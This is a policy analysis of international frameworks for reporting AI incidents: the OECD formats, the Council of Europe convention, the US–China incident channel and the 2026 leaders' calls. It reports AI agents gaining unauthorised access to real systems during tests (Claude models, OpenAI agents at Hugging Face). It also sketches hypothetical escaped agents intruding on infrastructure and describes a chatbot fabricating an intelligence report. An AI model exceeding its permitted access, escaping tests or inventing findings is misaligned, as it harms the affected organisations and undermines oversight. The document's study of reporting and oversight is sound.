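According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its staff confirm that a company is eligible, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but they do not assess the substance of the report. Companies must renew their reports every year. The OECD may remove a company from the official list if it fails to renew, gives inaccurate information or acts in a way that contradicts its report. Someone would first have to notice the contradiction, and removal is the only penalty.

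### A form for a single incident

The OECD's second format is for reporting events. The OECD wrote *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) to prepare for a common reporting framework. It distinguishes an *AI incident*, in which an AI system has led to harm, from an *AI hazard*, which could plausibly lead to harm. The framework followed in February 2025, with 29 fields in eight groups. The fields have to be general because a general-purpose model can do harm in almost any setting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) makes this point and adds that audits before release cannot catch everything, since new abilities may show up only afterwards.

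The table fills in the eight groups for a 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The facts come from the entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), and from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Group of fields | What it records | The Claude test breaches |
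|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title, description, dates | Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems between April and July 2026; Anthropic reported it on 30 July |
| Harm details | Type and severity of harm | Unauthorised access to computer systems; actual harm, so an incident and not a hazard |
| People and planet | Who was affected, and which AI principles are at stake | Three organisations; security and safety |
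| Economic context | The sector in which the system was in use | AI development, specifically security testing |
| Data and input | What went into the system | Tasks from a cybersecurity evaluation |
| AI model | The type of model | Large language models, run deliberately without cyber safeguards |
| Task and output | What the system was doing, and how independently | Carrying out attacks by itself, as the test required, but on real targets |
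| Other information | Anything else | An outside firm's test environment was wrongly configured and let the models reach the internet; Anthropic planned an independent review |

A person who has read the press coverage can fill in most of this in half an hour, and two governments that both used the format could compare their cases. The format is useful for statistics but less useful as a warning, because the fact that other developers needed most urgently is in the last row, which says that a test environment supplied by an outside firm had a route to the internet. If other companies were using the same environment, they needed its name and the faulty setting that week. None of the eight groups covers who should receive the report.

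An AI system wrote the summary in the monitor's entry, and the OECD attaches a notice that the entry does not represent its official views. The monitor draws on news coverage, so it can record an incident only after the press has reported it.

The format does not require any government to collect reports or any company to send them. A country can adopt the fields and still decide which events count, who has to file and whether to share the reports with other countries. Deadlines appear elsewhere, such as in the EU's code of practice. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

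### The Council of Europe convention

Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire lists the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law among the standards that a company may tick as one it uses. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and its obligations fall on governments. A framework convention sets out general duties and leaves the parties to settle the details later, in their own laws or further agreements.

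Under Article 25, the parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about aspects of AI that may have significant good or bad effects on human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This includes risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector. The article also encourages the parties to include other states and outside experts in these exchanges.

The word "shall" in Article 25 makes sharing information a legal duty, which none of the summit declarations or memoranda contains. The phrase "as appropriate" removes most of its force, since each government judges what is appropriate. The subject is also too broad to give any guidance. Either a report on how courts use translation software or a warning about a model that helps people make nerve agents would satisfy the article. The IAEA convention shows that a treaty can be much more specific, as it lists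 the facts to be shared, down to the height of a radioactive release.

Article 24 separately requires each party to report to the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's governing body, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The report describes what the government has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies. Much like the Hiroshima questionnaire, it covers measures rather than events, though here the respondent is a state. A government could therefore describe its new AI regulator in detail without including any of the regulator's findings.

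The Conference can do more than its first task. Under Article 23 it can recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty, consider amendments, help the parties exchange information on legal and technical developments, and help settle disputes amicably. It also decides the form of the periodic reports, but it cannot inspect or punish parties.

Much of the information that matters most for frontier AI may fall outside the treaty. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The article also excludes matters of national defence. A company's sale of a chatbot to the public is not a national security activity, so the treaty would still cover a harmful chatbot. But a government laboratory's test of whether the same chatbot can plan an attack on a power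 grid very likely is one, and the government could withhold the result without breaching the treaty.

Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is in tension with Article 25, which expressly mentions risks that arise in research. It is unclear whether the treaty covers a bad test score for an unreleased model, so a government that preferred not to share one would have a reasonable legal argument.

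Parties must apply the treaty's rules to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each party can choose to apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" to the same end. Two governments that have ratified the treaty may therefore have very different powers to obtain information from developers, which limits what they can share.

The United States, the UK, Israel, Norway and the European Union were among those that signed on the first day. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. All the G7 members are therefore signatories, with France, Germany and Italy included through the EU. China had no part in the drafting and has not signed. The Biden administration signed for the United States four months before it left office.

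The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. By the middle of 2025, no signatory had ratified it. The nuclear convention took effect much faster, but it followed the Chernobyl accident, and no comparable accident had put pressure on the governments in Vilnius.

### No obligation, or no detail

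| | Hiroshima code and questionnaire | OECD incident format | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is shared? | Code: test results, risks, attempts to bypass safeguards. Questionnaire: a company's practices | 29 fields about one event | "Relevant and useful information" |
| What triggers sharing? | Code: nothing. Questionnaire: the passing of a year | An incident or hazard, if someone has chosen to use the format | Nothing; each party judges what is appropriate |
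| By when? | Code: no deadline. Questionnaire: yearly | No deadline | No deadline for exchanges; first periodic report within two years |
| Between whom? | Companies to authorities, one another and the public | Whoever the adopting country decides | The parties; periodic reports go to their Conference |
| Under what protection? | Intellectual property; sensitive facts barred from the questionnaire | Left to the adopting country | National security may stay outside; defence always does |
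| Who checks? | The OECD, for completeness only | Nobody | The Conference, without powers of inspection |

Suppose a Norwegian hospital finds that an AI agent has been altering patients' drug doses, and hospitals in Japan use the same product. Neither the convention nor a compulsory Hiroshima questionnaire would get a warning to Japanese doctors in time. If both countries had ratified the convention, Norway would have a duty to exchange relevant information as appropriate, but its health ministry could reasonably wait until it had finished its own investigation, which might take a year. If the questionnaire were compulsory, the product's developer would have to explain once a year how it handles incidents in general.

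The missing detail therefore seems the more serious of the two gaps. If the current questionnaire were compulsory, Meta and xAI would have to answer it, but they would only be describing their procedures. A more precise duty in the treaty would change what ratifying governments have to send.

The OECD's incident format is detailed, but it leads to no reports because nobody has a duty to use it. Detail alone is therefore not enough. It is still easier to add than a new treaty duty, which would need another round of negotiation and ratification. The Conference of the Parties could recommend that members use the OECD's fields for exchanges under Article 25, and could suggest a trigger and a deadline for a short first notice, without reopening the treaty. The recommendation would not be binding, but it would make it much harder for a government to argue that its silence had been appropriate.

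This fix would work for the hospital, but it would do little for the finding that a new model can break into a defended network. A government would probably treat that finding as a matter of national security, which the convention allows.

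## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

China is outside most of the arrangements described so far, and the two summit declarations it shares with the United States require no reporting. In September 2026, however, the two governments agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI incidents. Each government's summary of the September summit describes the channel in a single sentence. American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, and each government accuses the other of hacking, so an accident between the two countries could do more damage than one between allies.

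### The talks from Geneva to New York

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", as Xu and Yang reported in *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024). The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and saw the talks as a matter of security and technology governance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Chinese government saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate.

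On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle applied to each country's own forces and did not require them to exchange information. China could, for example, connect an AI model to its early-warning radars without telling the United States and still abide by the understanding, as long as a general made the launch decision.

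Xiao (2026), a Tsinghua University researcher, noted in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* at the start of September 2026 that the two governments had held no formal AI dialogue since Geneva.

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 reopened the subject. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese foreign ministry's statement that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* describes the idea as discussed but not yet formalised. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that month that the two countries would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), republished by the Geneva Centre for Security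 Policy, takes his remark as a sign that even these two governments agree on some dangers. Rivals can easily agree on the danger from terrorists because neither has to admit a mistake.

The Chinese government said little in public over the summer. When a reporter asked on 7 September about news that talks might take place within weeks, its foreign ministry spokeswoman replied only that the two sides were in touch about AI (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

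Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how the system would work. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the Chinese commerce ministry later said that He Lifeng and Bessent would run the dialogue as part of their existing trade consultations and had already held the first session. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also reported a first dialogue just before the summit. Some later coverage called the November talks the first, but both governments called them the "next" exchange, so they evidently counted the September session.

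Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, traces the agreement to a near miss at sea. It cites a CNN report of 18 September about an intelligence analyst in US special operations who used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East that spring. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was taking nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it had no basis. CNN relied on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it did not know of the matter.

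The leaders had agreed to a dialogue in May, and the press was expecting talks eleven days before CNN published its story. Bessent and He met two days after the story appeared, so it may have added urgency to the plan for an incident channel, though neither government has linked the two.

### The September text, word by word

The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese State Council published its own on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

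| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree "on the establishment" of it |
| Its name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
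| Status of the channel | The two countries agreed "to establish" it | The two sides agree "to establish" it |
| Its description | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two passages are so close that officials must have worked from a common draft. They differ most clearly in what they call the technology. Trump told reporters that he dislikes the word "artificial" because it means fake, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese text uses "AI", although Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* reports that the foreign ministry had earlier expressed respect for the American wording.

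This difference in wording could matter if anyone applied the text strictly. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and a channel for incidents involving only such systems would cover almost nothing that has happened so far. The White House clearly means AI in general, but an official who did not want to report a fault in an ordinary chatbot could justify that more easily under the American wording than the Chinese.

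The dialogue and the channel are separate, which matches the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between exchanging knowledge and reporting events. By September, the two governments had held a meeting of the dialogue but had only agreed to create the channel. The dialogue is for exchanging "views", so a delegation can take part fully without disclosing any facts about a particular model.

Bessent had spoken on 20 September of a *notification* system, but the text five days later referred to a *communication* channel. A notification system implies a duty to inform the other side, whereas a government can leave a communication channel unused without breaking any promise. The change may reflect a Chinese objection, or it may be that Bessent was describing an American proposal and the text describes what both sides could accept.

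On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the arrangement was closer to the American approach of narrow talks on safety and warnings than to China's preference for broad rules under the United Nations. According to Zaobao, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the UN should be the main forum but said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes warmer remarks from the same briefing. The reporter's suggestion was reasonable, since the September text includes nothing about ethics, development or the UN.

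### What the governments have not settled

The text does not define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, suggested that the theft of a model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash might qualify. Each would need a different kind of official on the telephone, such as a counter-intelligence officer for a stolen model or a securities regulator for a market crash.

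The text also does not name an office on either side. According to Huxiu's commentary, Bessent was leading on the American side, but no Chinese body had clearly taken on the channel. Huxiu also describes a disagreement over who decides whether an event is a serious threat to national security. The country where an incident began could stay silent about an embarrassing one if it made that decision, while an affected country with the same power could demand an explanation for every suspicious login. Huxiu says the Chinese side insists on reciprocity and does not want one government to set the threshold alone.

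In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) added that the White House had given no start date for the channel. The text also doesn't specify what should happen after a call. Neither government has said whether the recipient would have to reply within a set time, hold back from retaliating while the other side investigates, or keep the information secret.

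| | Incident channel | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| What is shared? | Not specified | "Views" on risks and benefits |
| What triggers sharing? | An "incident", undefined | A scheduled meeting |
| By when? | No deadline, and no starting date for the channel | Next exchange due in November 2026 |
| Between whom? | The two governments; no office named | Bessent and He Lifeng |
| Under what protection? | None stated | None stated |
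| Who checks? | Nobody | Nobody |

The September text leaves about as much unanswered as the summit declarations do. Some of the gaps are to be expected, because the text is a plan for something that officials still have to design, whereas a declaration is finished when governments sign it.

### Three proposals for a trigger

VOA asked several American specialists what the channel should cover. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Recent cases included a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July and a breach of a government health data portal reported by Australia.

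Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage, whether physical or economic. He gave the example of a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked its network by accident. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished deliberate attacks using AI from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. She added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

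These proposals would produce very different numbers of calls. If an American laboratory's AI agent broke into a Chinese provincial tourist board's server and read hotel listings, Triolo's trigger would require a call and Chan's would not. Under Sisson's scheme, it would count as a research accident but would be unlikely to reach a president. The error over the cargo ship does not fit any of the proposals well, because nobody broke into anything and the harm would have come from soldiers who believed a false report.

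Triolo's trigger seems the best of the three for preventing a misunderstanding, because it applies before anyone knows how much harm has been done. An intruder in a hospital's network looks much the same in the first hour whether or not the hospital later has to close. This trigger would also produce many trivial calls, which the two governments could reduce by limiting the rule to government systems, hospitals, banks and utilities. Chan's trigger would work better for a direct channel to senior officials, who will stop answering if most calls are trivial.

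Triolo also argued that, whatever the trigger, before the two governments could agree on a threshold for telling each other, each would need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. He suggested that technical staff run the channel, either in existing AI safety bodies or in new regulators.

GCSP's article compares some of the domestic reporting rules. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including the theft of model weights. New York's law allows about 72 hours for reporting, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. Because the American examples are state laws, a report may first reach a state official, while the federal government handles communication with Beijing. If a developer in New York took the full 72 hours and nobody alerted China sooner, the Chinese government could spend three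 days trying to determine whether it was under attack.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The Chinese foreign ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures", according to VOA's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*.

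The Straits Times reports that earlier in the month Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for making sure that people keep the final say. His stated purpose for the talks had changed several times. In May he described the goal as a protocol against terrorists, and on 20 September as a notification system. After the Washington summit, Yeni Şafak reports, he spoke of protocols for agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Best practices for testing are the least sensitive item on this list, and the American delegation could have made a respectable start by sharing the public guide from the institutes' network.

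Most of the specialists who spoke to VOA had low expectations. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Others suggested that a first exchange about recent incidents and safety practices would count as success. The channel was apparently on the agenda, because a caption in Jornal do Comércio's *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026) says its details were due for discussion that day.

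The leaders publicly took different positions. Trump told the APEC leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two approaches.

The most specific result anyone has described is about weapons. Rediff (2026) quotes Bessent telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This goes further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but his two statements differ in scope. A small drone that independently picks and attacks a single lorry would violate the first and probably not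 the second. Rediff also quotes the official Chinese account, which is more general than Bessent's. In it, Xi asks for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move from a president who had resisted regulation, and notes that nobody had said what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them, or how they would apply. The announcement need not contradict his speech in Shenzhen, because an arrangement between two presidents is not the "globalist" regulation he had rejected. But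 a guardrail in the usual sense limits what a country's own companies or forces may do, and two governments could adopt the same limits without warning each other of an accident.

By 28 November, neither government appeared to have announced a second session of the Bessent–He dialogue or said that the channel was operating. Officials may count the leaders' discussion of AI in Shenzhen as the November exchange, or they may have opened a line between two offices without telling the press. Secrecy would be an odd choice for a channel meant to calm people in a crisis, though, because officials beyond the few who negotiated it need to know how to use it.

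### What a call could prevent

The best argument for the channel is the risk of mistaken attribution, in which a country misjudges who carried out an attack or why. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November, asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". The Straits Times, which quotes him, reports that he thought a hotline could be a step in the right direction. A Tsinghua University scholar fears the same confusion, according to a summary in the newsletter aisafetychina. She considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow steps such as communication about incidents.

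Suppose engineers at a Chinese power company notice hundreds of logins from servers rented from an American cloud provider. The intruders are AI agents that have escaped from a test at an American laboratory, but the engineers can't distinguish them from a military hacking unit, which could rent the same servers and use the same methods. If the Chinese government believes it is seeing preparations for a blackout, it may cut off networks, retaliate against an American utility or put forces on alert.

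If American AI agents broke into Chinese systems by accident, a call from Washington saying so would help only a little, since an attacker would say the same. The caller would also have to share details an attacker would keep secret, such as every address the agents were using, every account they had taken over and every weakness they had found. An attacker who handed over that list would lose its access, so the list would be good evidence of an honest mistake. Chinese engineers could also use it immediately to shut the agents out.

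The Chinese power company might well notice the agents before the American laboratory does. A rule that only requires the country of origin to notify would then be of little use in the first hours, and China would need a way to ask whether the agents were American and get a quick answer. The World Health Organization's rule that countries answer its questions about outbreaks within 24 hours could serve as a model, though power grids would need a faster reply. Letting China ask also copes better with gaps in domestic reporting, because an American official with a list of suspicious network addresses can call the laboratories and ask about them.

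Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua researcher, told The Straits Times that the two governments do not need to trust each other before setting up such a channel, only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities. He said designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help to clarify facts and intentions. He is right about setting up the channel, but whoever receives a call will still have to decide whether to believe it.

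### Competition and model copying

Trump himself objected the day after the September announcement. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he told reporters in remarks carried by CBS News. He put the American lead at a year or more. Before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

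The American lead is hard to measure. Huxiu cites a gap of only 39 points between the best American and Chinese models in a ranking based on users' preferences, which means people would choose the American model's answer about 55% of the time. But preferences in conversation are a poor measure of the ability to break into networks. The leading American models did much better at this than China's Kimi K3 in the joint British and American assessment.

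Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Chan thinks the president's confidence helps, because a leader who believes he is ahead is freer to approve talks.

Trump's objection applies strongly to sharing the details of how a model works or the results of detailed tests. It is much weaker against a notice that some agents have escaped, listing the addresses they are using, because this would teach a Chinese laboratory almost nothing about building a better model. Sharing the list of weaknesses the agents had found would be riskier, because it could include a flaw in software that American companies also run, and the Chinese government would learn of it before they had repaired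 it. An American official might therefore want to send the addresses immediately but wait to disclose the flaw until the software's maker had a fix. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, but the September text has nothing on this.

American accusations of theft are another source of mistrust. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies thought that the Chinese government probably knew, and China called the charge groundless. It would be better to leave copying to the trade negotiators, because if the two governments count it as an incident, much of the traffic on the channel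 could consist of accusations, and officials would come to expect a complaint each time the other side made contact.

The two governments kept meeting despite their disputes in 2026. Bessent and He met twelve days after the accusations, and the leaders met three days after the new chip rule. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by The Straits Times, thought the governments could easily set up a notification system but doubted they would use it effectively. Harjani also noted that it would do little to reduce competition between companies, and the newspaper named private-sector involvement as a missing element.

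### How earlier hotlines performed

Berkowitz notes that some people compare the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The Washington–Moscow link, which opened in 1963, was a teleprinter, and the two governments used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The record of such links between Washington and Beijing is much less encouraging.

The American and Chinese governments agreed in 1998 to set up a direct line between their presidents. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times. Jiang Zemin, then China's president, did not take President Clinton's call until a week later. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. Chinese officials again did not answer the American embassy's calls for hours, while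 China held the surveillance plane's crew.

The two defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between military commanders and other defence meetings. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart the same day. The two governments pledged in November 2023 to resume the defence talks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). In September 2026 they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News, which suggests that neither considered the existing arrangements sufficient.

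The equipment worked in these cases, but no Chinese official had permission to answer. China's leaders may have wanted time to agree on a position before anyone spoke, and they have also used silence to show displeasure. Geopolitechs' account of Geneva is worrying because a government that values AI talks mainly as part of a good relationship has a reason to suspend them when the relationship is bad. The new dialogue is also part of the trade consultations, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it. If the channel depends on the same officials, it could go unanswered when it is most needed.

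A closer precedent dates from September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments should respond promptly to each other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity. They also agreed on a hotline for problems in handling the requests. Under this arrangement, an exchange starts with the victim's question, which is what the power company in the example would need. But the ministerial meetings that supported the arrangement lapsed after 2017, and American officials soon accused China of breaking the same agreement's promise not to steal commercial secrets.

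Calls on an AI channel might be more likely to be answered than calls on the military ones if dedicated technical staff ran it, as Triolo suggests. A duty engineer could confirm that forty addresses belong to a runaway test without making the political gesture that a defence minister cannot avoid when he takes an American call during a crisis. Both governments would have to tell their engineers in advance that they may answer without asking permission.

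## The leaders' calls of September and November 2026

The channel between Washington and Beijing includes only those two governments. In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had got out of tests and into real systems, other leaders tried to involve more countries. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN in New York on 21 September, and France collected signatures for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Both are non-binding and ask for better reporting of serious incidents. The Call for Control also proposes a new international institution. The signatories of the Paris Call include AI companies.

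### The Call for Control and who signed it

The official text, which fits on a page, is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It addresses three groups:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for qualified outside evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted testing.
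- UN member states should look into creating an institution to oversee frontier AI.

The signatories "call for" these measures, which is about as strong as the Bletchley Declaration's "encourage". As governments, they could do much of this themselves, but they don't promise to. The word "mandatory" is also odd in a request to companies, because only a legislature can make a test compulsory.

The call launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The other countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

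Reports disagree about whether France endorsed the call, but it is not on the official launch list. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) also lists France as absent, along with the United States, China and Britain. The call stayed open for endorsement, so later additions may explain some of the disagreement. President Macron does not seem to oppose an international body in principle. When he met Pope Leo XIV in Paris, he called for one to keep a few companies or states from controlling the most powerful models, according to the Bulgarian site Taralej.

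The four absent countries are home to nearly all the leading developers. Iceland and Kazakhstan cannot order a Californian company to hand over an unreleased model for testing, but the EU can at least set conditions for selling a model in its market. Von der Leyen's signature therefore probably matters most to the companies.

### Three ways to read "shared reporting"

The September call addresses incidents only where it urges governments to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". Journalists interpreted this phrase differently. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, governments should report serious incidents to one another, whereas Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) describes joint reporting mechanisms. The English wording could also have a weaker meaning,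 that countries should merely use the same form.

Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory gets into the booking system of a Norwegian ferry company. If governments agree to report to one another, Norway would tell Kenya, Singapore and the other governments what had happened. If they set up a joint mechanism, Norway would send one report to a common office, where the others could find it. If they agree only on a common format, Norway could fill in the 29 fields of the OECD's incident format without sharing the report.

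Direct notice between governments would be quickest for two neighbours that already work together. A common office would help a small country such as Moldova more, because it can hardly maintain working contacts with nineteen other governments. Either would improve on the summit declarations, but the leaders did not choose between them.

They also left "serious" undefined, and "safety" may be too narrow. English speakers in the field often call the theft of a model a *security* incident and reserve *safety* for harm the model itself does. A government that wanted to keep a theft quiet could use this distinction. The drafters may not have intended it, since Norwegian uses one word, *sikkerhet*, for both.

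### An institution that would convene states

The leaders want UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Verification would presumably mean checking a claim about a model, such as a developer's assurance that it can't help anyone make a nerve agent. An institution could "enable" verification by approving outside testers, without employing any inspectors. The report on cash.ch describes a body that would set binding standards and carry out checks, which goes further than the English text.

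A *capability threshold* is much the same as the risk thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to draft proposals for. The ministers did not say what should happen when a model crossed a threshold, whereas the Call for Control would have governments meet.

Somebody would have to tell the institution when a model crossed the threshold. The developer would usually know first, perhaps weeks before release, followed by any AI safety institute with early access. The September text does not call for either to inform the institution. Incident reports would not be enough, because a model can cross the threshold in a test without harming anybody. If the institution had to rely on what companies publish, governments might meet only after the model was on sale.

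They might also disagree about whether it had crossed the line, because a model close to the line may pass a test on one attempt and fail it on the next, as the institutes' joint tests showed. The institution would need rules on who runs the tests, how many attempts count, and whose result prevails.

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews. The comparison works well for convening states and passing on warnings, but less well for verification. IAEA inspectors measure uranium and plutonium at known sites, and missing material leaves a gap in the accounts. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, and physical measurements can't show what a model is able to do. The IAEA also had both the United States and the Soviet Union as members from its first year.

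AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the project is a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said politicians are losing control of the companies rather than of the technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and their companies with fines in the billions.

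He is probably right about how long a treaty would take. The Council of Europe's AI convention was slow to attract ratifications, and it requires much less than verification. But prosecutions would not replace the reporting that the leaders want. Fining an American developer two years after its agents broke into a Kenyan bank would not help the bank's engineers during the break-in, and the prospect of prison would make executives slower to volunteer the facts. Hacking laws also tend to require intent, which is hard to prove when nobody told the software to break in.

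Hindustan Times notes that the call does not set up an agency, specify thresholds or make testing compulsory. Some of the call's signatories took further steps in the following weeks. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that Norway's government was working on a new AI safety strategy in October. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) says that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. When reporters asked Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed mainly to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

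### From Évian to the Paris Call

The Paris Call continued discussions from the G7 summit in Évian, where Macron hosted a lunch on 17 June for leaders and more than a dozen AI executives. Days earlier, the American government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026) reports that Macron was glad Washington took the dangers seriously but called its reaction "strictly nationalist". He wanted the agencies responsible for security and cybersecurity to start by cooperating with one another.

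At the same lunch, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing and provide impartial analysis of risks. Three months later, Finland and Norway proposed a similar institution, but theirs included verification and thresholds. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, described the consensus as "we need something".

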